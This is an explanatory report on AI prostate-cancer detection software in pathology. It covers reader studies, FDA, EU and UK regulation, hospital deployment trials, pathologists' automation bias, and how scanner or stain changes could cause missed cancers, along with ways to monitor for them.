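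The summary describes a two-week washout, but the published numbers look like those from a sequential study. Pathologists missed cancer in 113 readings without the software and corrected 41 of them after the software flagged the slide. Adding those 41 to the original 1,074 correct readings gives 1,115, exactly the total reported for the arm with software. The totals also match in this way for benign slides and for each pathologist. Independent readings two weeks apart would almost certainly have produced some other changes, so both totals are probably based on the same first reading.

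Under that interpretation of the data, specificity could not have risen, because the software can only prompt a pathologist to reconsider a benign diagnosis. The readers in Paige's study also saw when the software found nothing suspicious, and on average they moved 9.1 benign slides from "defer" to "no cancer". This helped to offset false alarms, but this reassurance would be dangerous if the network had missed a cancer.

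The pathologists in Ibex's reader study corrected only 36% of the cancers they had missed, and individual results ranged from none of six to eight of nine. In the stand-alone study, the software had found about 81% of missed cancers. The two studies used different slides, but the gap suggests that the pathologists rejected many of the software's correct flags.

The balance also depends on how common missed cancers are. Suppose pathologists call 10,000 slides benign and 100 of them contain cancer. At the rates in the study, the software would lead them to correct 36 of the misses and to change 347 correct benign readings. Special stains could resolve many of the changed readings but would add work and delay.

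### Products authorised since

In April 2026, Innolitics' *AI/ML in Digital Pathology and the Software-as-an-IVD Paradigm* (2026) counted seven whole-slide algorithms that the FDA had authorised. Four were older programs for scoring special stains, and the other three were Paige Prostate, Ibex's product and ArteraAI Prostate. No third cancer detector appears to have reached the US market since then.

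ArteraAI Prostate predicts how prostate cancer will progress in patients already diagnosed with it. According to Innolitics, its developers trained it on whether patients later had metastases or died of the disease. A reader study of detection would not test these predictions, which have to be checked against years of follow-up.

Many other programs are available only for research. Pharmaceutical Manufacturer's *Leica Biosystems brings Tempus pathology products to Aperio AI Store* describes Paige PanCancer Detect, which looks for suspicious areas in more than 40 cancer types. Laboratories may not use it for diagnosis. In August 2026, Leica Biosystems (2026) announced FDA clearance of quality-control software that flags pen marks, blur and similar faults. This software could catch some of the artefacts that caused Paige's false alarms, but a laboratory can run a cancer detector without it.

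### What the FDA's rules require

When the FDA authorised Paige Prostate, it created a device class with conditions, called special controls, for all later products of the same type. Innolitics' *QPN · Software Algorithm Device To Assist Users In Digital Pathology* reproduces them in full. Several concern the same problems as the research on shortcuts:

- The training set must cover variation in how laboratories prepare tissue. The examples include fixation, slide processing, multiple sites and patient demographics.
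- The company must validate the software on an independent set of slides and check whether it points to the right area.
- A precision study must measure variation within and between scanners, between operators and between sites.
- A reader study must compare pathologists with and without the software.
- The labelling must break results down by relevant confounders, such as patient demographics and scanning equipment, "as applicable". It must also describe situations in which the software may fail.

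These rules leave room for judgement. They give "multiple sites" only as an example of the variation a training set should cover, and Paige Prostate's training slides all came from one hospital. The decision summary reports patients' race but not accuracy by race.

As a further safeguard, the label must list the compatible scanners and viewing software, and include an instruction to use the product alongside a complete examination of the slide. A hospital that buys another scanner model can't assume that the performance established for authorisation still applies. However, even two laboratories with the same Philips scanner may produce very different colours because their staining differs, and the special controls don't require a purchaser to test the software on its own slides.

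### Change plans and new scanners

A company that wants to add a scanner normally has to validate it and may need a new FDA submission. In a predetermined change control plan, the company describes the changes it intends to make and the tests they must pass, and the FDA reviews the plan with the original product. If a later change falls within the plan and passes the tests, the company can make it without another submission.

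Innolitics' *AI in the Pathology Lab* describes these plans as increasingly standard. The FDA authorised one for ArteraAI Breast, another prognostic product, in May 2026, but Ibex's clearance did not include one. Paige Prostate's authorisation covers a locked version of the software that does not learn from new patients.

In August 2026, Proscia (2026) obtained a plan that allows it to add FDA-cleared scanners, displays and image formats to its slide-viewing platform. Viewing software only has to show a pathologist a faithful image. A cancer detector would need stricter tests, because a network may respond to differences that people can't see. Its manufacturer should scan the same slides on the old and new scanners, keep the threshold fixed, and set a limit in advance on how many results may change, because the AUC can stay the same even when individual results change.

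### European and British rules

According to Tempus' *AI-enabled Digital Pathology*, Paige Prostate's European label covers four scanners: one from Philips, two from Leica and one from Hamamatsu. The product is therefore approved for use with more scanners in Europe than in the United States.

The EU's In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation (IVDR) has applied since May 2022. It puts software for diagnosing cancer in class C, the second-highest of four risk classes, so an independent organisation called a notified body must assess it. Some products sold under the previous rules can stay on the market until the end of 2028 if their makers meet earlier deadlines. Makers must provide evidence of analytical and clinical performance and keep collecting data once the product is on sale. They must also control known sources of interference, which could reasonably include ink or blur. However, the regulation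 doesn't require a specific test for shortcuts.

Histofy's *First Regulatory Approved AI for Counting of Dividing Cells for Multiple Cancers* (2026) announced the European approval, in November 2026, of software that counts dividing cells in seven tumour types. In a supporting study with 13 pathologists, the software cut the average time for a count from nearly five minutes to just over two and made the pathologists more consistent. Greater consistency doesn't show that the counts were more accurate, because pathologists who all follow the same wrong count will also agree.

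The EU's AI Act comes closer to requiring an audit for shortcuts. It classifies AI in products that a notified body must assess as high-risk, and requires developers to examine their data for possible biases and use data suited to the setting where the product will operate. The 2024 law set these duties to start in August 2027 for medical products, and the European Commission later proposed August 2028. As of December 2026, companies selling detectors do not yet have to meet them.

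Great Britain has its own device regulations but accepts products with a valid IVDR mark until at least June 2030. Northern Ireland follows the EU regulation. A company with European approval can therefore sell a detector in the UK without first testing it on British slides.

### Which research tests the rules cover

The FDA's special controls are the most detailed of these rules on slides and scanners:

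| Test | Under the FDA's special controls | In the Paige and Ibex summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Independent validation slides | Required | Paige reports no patients shared with development |
| Checking where the software points | Required | Both |
| Repeat scans of the same slides | Required | Both, apparently on one scanner model |
| Pathologists with and without the software | Required | Both |
| Accuracy by patient group | Required where applicable | Neither |
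| Separate results for each outside hospital | Not specified | Neither |
| The same tissue with different stains | Not specified | Neither |
| Negative controls or altered colours | Not specified | Neither |
| Effect on the patient's final diagnosis | Not specified | Neither |

A company can voluntarily run any of the tests that the rules don't specify, and may have run some without publishing the results. Of the required tests, checking the location is the most useful for detecting reliance on a shortcut such as a pen mark outside the tumour. Like a heat map, it is much less useful for detecting reliance on stain colour.

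The company could fill part of that gap with little extra work by altering the colours of its validation images. It already has the slides, the diagnoses and a locked network, so it could shift the stain across the range found in laboratories and count how many results cross the threshold. A regulator could ask for that count without requiring the company to explain how its network works.

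## Studies of use in hospitals and how a shortcut could harm patients

In a reader study, the answers don't affect any patient's treatment, but when a hospital uses a detector for real diagnoses, its pathologists must decide how far to trust the result and which extra tests to skip. Studies in England and the Netherlands have found that pathologists order fewer extra stains when they have such software. They provide much less evidence about missed cancers, the most serious harm a shortcut could cause.

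### Prostate biopsies in three English hospitals

The ARTICULATE PRO study introduced Paige Prostate at NHS centres in Oxford, Coventry and Bristol. Browning, Colling and colleagues (2026), in *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting*, describe 1,613 cases, each covering one patient's biopsies. The 11 pathologists, all specialists in urological pathology, read 1,049 of these with the software. The hospitals introduced it in stages:

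1. Pathologists reported 564 cases without the software, as a baseline.
2. A small pilot let them get used to it.
3. In 386 cases at two of the hospitals, they recorded a diagnosis before they saw the software's result. Certain disagreements then required an extra stain or a second opinion.
4. In 604 cases, they could consult the software from the start.

The extra stains were immunohistochemistry, which uses antibodies to mark particular proteins and helps to settle doubtful cases.

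| Outcome | Result |
|---|---|
| Diagnosis or grade changed after seeing the software's result | 21 of 386 cases (5.4%) |
| Changes that could have affected the patient's care | 5 of 386 cases (1.3%) |
| Cases with extra stains | 36% without the software, 21% with it |
| Time from the sample's arrival to the report | About 30 hours shorter at one hospital, no significant change at the other two |
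| Cancers missed by both pathologist and software | Not measured |

Only two of the 21 changes concerned whether cancer was present. One diagnosis changed from benign to low-grade cancer, and the other from benign to atypical small acinar proliferation (ASAP), a label for glands that look suspicious but don't prove cancer. In the first case, the pathologist had already seen the suspicious spot and waited for the software before ordering a stain. According to Browning and colleagues, the pathologist would have ordered the stain even without the software.

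The other 19 changes were to the cancer's grade. In ten of them, the final grade matched neither the pathologist's original grade nor the software's. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from the second opinion. The study had no comparison group in which pathologists got second opinions without the software, so it can't separate the two effects.

On its own, the software missed two of more than 700 patients with a definite cancer, but the study may have undercounted its misses. The software's results were compared with the final diagnosis, which pathologists had made with the software's help. If both missed a tumour, the case was counted as correctly benign. A cancer case also counted as detected if the software flagged any of the patient's slides, even a benign one.

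Two hospitals used Philips scanners and the third used a Hamamatsu. All three used the same software without local tuning. Browning and colleagues don't describe any hospital changing its scanner or stain during the study, so the results don't show whether the software would remain accurate after such a change.

The title of the University of Oxford's announcement, *Study shows AI can be safely deployed in NHS prostate cancer diagnosis* (2026), is more confident than the evidence on missed cancers supports. According to the paper, safe use depends on training, monitoring and audit. Paige helped to design the study and write the paper but did not analyse the data.

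### Two trials in Utrecht

University Medical Center Utrecht ran two trials to test whether software could reduce the use of immunohistochemistry. CONFIDENT-B covered sentinel lymph nodes, the first nodes breast cancer is likely to reach, and CONFIDENT-P evaluated Paige Prostate on prostate biopsies. According to the ISRCTN trial registration, *Clinical implementation of artificial intelligence assistance in pathology workflow*, neither trial assigned patients at random, and Paige helped fund the work.

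*Clinical implementation of artificial-intelligence-assisted detection of breast cancer metastases* (van Dooijeweert, Flach and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of CONFIDENT-B. Pathologists using the software were 32% less likely to use immunohistochemistry, although the confidence interval runs from 12% to 65%. The hospital saved about €3,000. Van Dooijeweert and colleagues also report that pathologists worked faster with the software and that their sensitivity improved by up to 30%.

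*Prospective clinical implementation of Paige Prostate Detect* (Flach and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of CONFIDENT-P, a study of 82 patients, 64 of whom had cancer. Pathologists used 45% less immunohistochemistry per patient with detected cancer in the software group, which saved €1,700 (34 stains at €50 each). They felt confident or highly confident in 80% of their diagnoses with the software and 56% without it.

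The trial's rules may explain some of the saving. Pathologists in the control group received immunohistochemistry along with the routine slides, while those in the software group ordered it only as needed. A pathologist without software could also skip the extra stain on an obvious cancer, but the trial had no group that worked this way.

CONFIDENT-P also had a safeguard that the English study lacked. Pathologists in the software group still had to order immunohistochemistry for every slide on which they saw no cancer. The extra stain could reveal a tumour that both the pathologist and the software had missed. The Utrecht team's earlier article, *Implementation of Artificial Intelligence in Diagnostic Practice*, describes how difficult it is to build a reference standard into routine work and gives staining all negative cases as one solution.

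The English hospitals left this decision to the pathologist. In a survey at the end of that study, eight pathologists ranked support for a benign diagnosis as the software's most useful function. Some of the stains they no longer ordered might therefore have revealed a false negative.

CONFIDENT-P was too small to show a moderate change in accuracy. With 64 cancer patients split between two groups, a fall of 10 percentage points in sensitivity would affect about three people.

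### How often pathologists accept wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a computer's advice without checking it properly. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) measured it in 28 pathologists, trainees and other pathology staff. The participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later they repeated the task with a CNN's estimates on the screen.

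The errors in the experiment came from a real network trained on a single breast cancer collection. The researchers attribute them to differences between that collection and the others used, so the participants faced the kind of error that could occur when a network is moved to another laboratory.

An estimate of the share of tumour cells counted as correct if it was on the same side of 25% as the true percentage, because 25% is the minimum for a common type of DNA test. In 67 of the 560 estimates made with the software, participants switched to the software's side of that limit. This corrected a mistake in 29 cases and replaced a correct answer with a wrong one in 38. Estimates were still closer to the true percentage on average with the software. When participants had no time limit, the average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points.

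Rosbach and colleagues report an automation bias rate of 7% (38 of 560 estimates). The 560 include all the estimates for which the software was right, so the rate doesn't show how often participants followed it when it was wrong. If the software had contradicted a correct first answer 150 times, for example, participants would have followed it about 25% of the time. However, the experiment had no group that repeated the task unaided, so some of the changes may have had nothing to do with the advice.

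Participants made half the estimates under a ten-second countdown. They abandoned a correct answer 19 times with the countdown and 19 times without it. In those cases, their average error was 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it, but 19 cases per condition are too few to be sure of the difference.

In a later analysis of the same experiment, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, examined how far each estimate moved towards the software's:

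reliance = distance moved from the first estimate / (distance moved + distance still left to the software's estimate)

If a participant first estimates 20%, the software gives 40%, and the participant's final answer is 30%, reliance is 10 / (10 + 10) = 0.5. Average reliance was 0.49 without the countdown and 0.55 with it, so participants gave the software about as much weight as their own judgement. More experienced participants relied on the software less.

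People who felt more confident while using the software also tended to rely on it more. The higher confidence in the Utrecht trial is therefore not good evidence that pathologists were checking the software carefully.

Estimating a percentage is different from deciding whether a biopsy contains cancer, and no patient depended on the answers. Pathologists can also trust software too little, as those in Ibex's reader study did when they rejected many correct flags.

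### From a new scanner to a missed cancer

Suppose a detector relies partly on colour, and a hospital replaces its scanner with one that renders colour differently. Some slides with cancer now score below the fixed threshold. The software gives no error message, because it has processed the images normally. It reports to the pathologist that it found nothing suspicious.

A fault in the software affects every pathologist in the department at once, whereas one pathologist's lapse affects one patient and a colleague may notice it. A second opinion may not help much if the second pathologist has also seen the software's result. In ARTICULATE PRO, for example, the second pathologist knew both the software's answer and the first pathologist's.

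In a hypothetical laboratory that examines 10,000 prostate biopsies a year, 4,000 (40%) of them with cancer, software with 97% sensitivity would leave 120 cancers unflagged. If its sensitivity fell to 87%, it would leave 520 unflagged, or 400 more. A pathologist who always followed the software would miss all 400 of these additional cancers. One who judged every slide independently and found 89.5% of cancers, the unaided average in Paige Prostate's reader study, would miss about 42 of them.

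Most readers will be somewhere in between. If a pathologist accepts the software's negative result without checking for a share r of the unflagged cancers, then:

missed cancers = unflagged cancers × (r + (1 − r) × 0.105)

| How the pathologist treats negative results | Missed at 97% sensitivity | Missed at 87% sensitivity | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks every slide independently | 13 | 55 | 42 |
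| Accepts one in five without checking | 34 | 148 | 114 |
| Accepts all of them | 120 | 520 | 400 |

The table assumes that pathologists accept every correct flag. Without software, the same pathologist would miss 420 of the 4,000 cancers (10.5%). Even at 87% sensitivity, the software would prevent more misses than it caused unless the pathologist accepted more than about 79% of its false negatives. If the pathologist corrected only 40% of the misses that the software flagged, this limit would drop to about 31%.

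The figure of 89.5% may not apply to the cancers that the software misses. If the software misses a tumour because the tumour is tiny, a pathologist will probably struggle too, but a tumour missed because of the stain may be obvious to anyone who looks.

These figures are per biopsy, and a patient usually has several. If a patient has two cancerous biopsies and the software has 87% sensitivity, the chance that it misses both is 1.7% if the errors are independent. But if a pale batch of stain causes the errors, both biopsies are probably affected, because the laboratory has probably stained them the same way. In the worst case, the errors always occur together, and the chance of missing both is 13%.

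The way the software displays its results can add to the risk. Paige Prostate can fade tissue it classifies as benign so that suspicious areas stand out, but this can also fade a tumour it has missed. Browning and colleagues advise pathologists to keep examining all the tissue on every slide, which would limit the harm but also reduce the time saved.

### False alarms and unequal harm

A change of equipment can also raise the scores of benign slides. In the same laboratory, a fall in specificity from 94% to 84% would add 600 false alarms a year among the 6,000 benign biopsies. If the pathologist also called a benign biopsy cancer, the patient could receive unnecessary treatment. Pathologists who see frequent false alarms may start to ignore correct flags.

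The harm may fall mainly on one group of patients. If four hospitals of equal size share a detector, and its sensitivity falls from 97% to 87% at only one of them, the overall figure is still 94.5%. Patients at that hospital bear all the extra risk. If they are poorer or more often from an ethnic minority than patients elsewhere, the risk falls more heavily on those groups. Researchers auditing training data have already found differences in error between patient groups. Browning and colleagues give patients' ages but not their ethnicity, so we can't tell from their study whether the software worked equally well across ethnic groups.

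### Recorded errors and incident reports

At one of the three English hospitals, a team of clinicians, engineers and Paige staff looked for ways in which the software could cause harm. Jia, Verrill and colleagues (2025), in *A deployment safety case for AI-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis*, list eight hazards and describe several errors from actual use:

- The software flagged a benign, inflamed slide as cancer. The patient had cancer in another biopsy, so the overall diagnosis did not change.
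- It correctly flagged a slide with a 0.6 mm tumour but marked a benign spot as the most suspicious place. A separate map did highlight the tumour, along with some benign tissue.
- It gave a tumour a higher grade than the pathologist did.

Jia and colleagues also mention a case from an earlier study of stored slides. A pathologist had correctly diagnosed cancer, and the software also flagged the slide as suspicious, but it marked a benign spot, and the pathologist changed the diagnosis to benign. No patient was at risk, but the case shows that a correct flag can mislead a pathologist if the software marks the wrong place.

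The team rated a false negative as unlikely but potentially fatal. Its listed safeguards include immunohistochemistry, which pathologists ordered less often once they had the software. The team listed blurred slides and results attached to the wrong patient among the causes, but not a new scanner or a change of stain. It based its ratings on its own experience with the software, not on measured error rates.

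None of these examples is a confirmed case of a shortcut injuring a patient. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents based on news reports. One entry, *AI Cancer Pathology Tools Risk Unreliable Diagnoses Due to Shortcut Learning*, covers the University of Warwick's research on molecular markers. The monitor lists this entry as a hazard rather than an incident because nobody had reported any harm.

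That entry is about research, so it can't show that no patient has been harmed. Regulators keep separate records of medical device recalls and injuries, but those could also miss this kind of failure. A cancer that the software fails to flag may be discovered only years later, and the hospital may then attribute the missed diagnosis to the pathologist alone.

### Checks before and after launch

A hospital can test a detector on its own slides before pathologists start using it. The Oxford-led project required internal validation, followed by approval from the department and the NHS trust. Jia and colleagues point out that many hospitals are still developing such procedures. The Royal College of Pathologists has said it intends to publish detailed guidelines, and the College of American Pathologists has provisional ones.

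One way to validate software is a silent trial, in which it analyses new patients' slides but doctors don't see the results. *Real-world deployment of a fine-tuned pathology foundation model* (Campanella, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) reports a silent trial of EAGLE, a model that predicts *EGFR* mutations in lung cancer. The researchers chose its thresholds using earlier patients, then ran it alongside the hospital's normal tests. Its AUC in the trial was 0.890, close to the 0.896 on comparable samples from the earlier patients.

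The silent trial took place at Memorial Sloan Kettering, which had also supplied the training slides, so it did not test EAGLE at a new laboratory. The researchers also tested EAGLE on slides from elsewhere, including one set that they scanned on three machines. The AUC was between 0.870 and 0.884 on all three, but the correlation between individual slides' scores from two scanners was as low as 0.828. The researchers call this robust, but EAGLE's thresholds are close to 0 and 1, and a small change in score could move a patient across one of them.

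Once a network is in use, a laboratory can check it by rescanning a fixed set of control slides every week. If the set included 100 cancer slides, a fall in sensitivity from 97% to 87% would leave ten more of them unflagged. This test detects a scanner problem quickly, but it can't detect a change in staining because the laboratory stained the control slides long ago. To detect a staining change, technicians would need to cut and stain fresh slices from stored blocks of known tumour.

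The laboratory can also track the scores of its routine slides. If specificity stays at 94%, the same fall in sensitivity would lower the share of biopsies flagged from 42.4% to 38.4%. With about 190 biopsies a week, the standard error of that share is 3.6 percentage points, so the drop would be hard to detect in one week's figures. Over three months, the standard error falls to about 1 point and the drop becomes clear, but by then the software would have failed to flag about 100 more cancers.

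Score monitoring can also mislead because a busy screening campaign or a new referral pattern can change the share of flagged slides while the software is working normally. If false alarms rose from 6% to 12.7% of benign biopsies while sensitivity fell to 87%, the two changes would cancel out and the share would stay at 42.4%. Tracking the full range of scores separately for each scanner would make such a decline in accuracy less likely to go unnoticed.

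Any planned change to the scanner, its software or the stain is a reason to repeat the validation. In radiology, the Royal College of Radiologists' *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* includes an appendix on the impact of AI software and scanner updates. A pathology department can keep its old scanner until it has compared it with the new one on the same slides. If the results differ too much, the department can't adjust Paige Prostate's threshold, which is fixed, so it would have to correct the images, wait for a new version of the software or go back to working without it.

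None of these checks measures how many cancers the pathologist and the software both miss. The laboratory could estimate this by ordering immunohistochemistry for a random sample of the biopsies that both called benign. In the example above, if pathologists accepted every negative result, a sample of 100 would contain about two cancers if the software's sensitivity were 97% and eight if it were 87%. If pathologists checked every slide independently, only about 1% of these biopsies would contain cancer even at 87% sensitivity, and the laboratory would need a sample of about 1,000 to find ten cancers.
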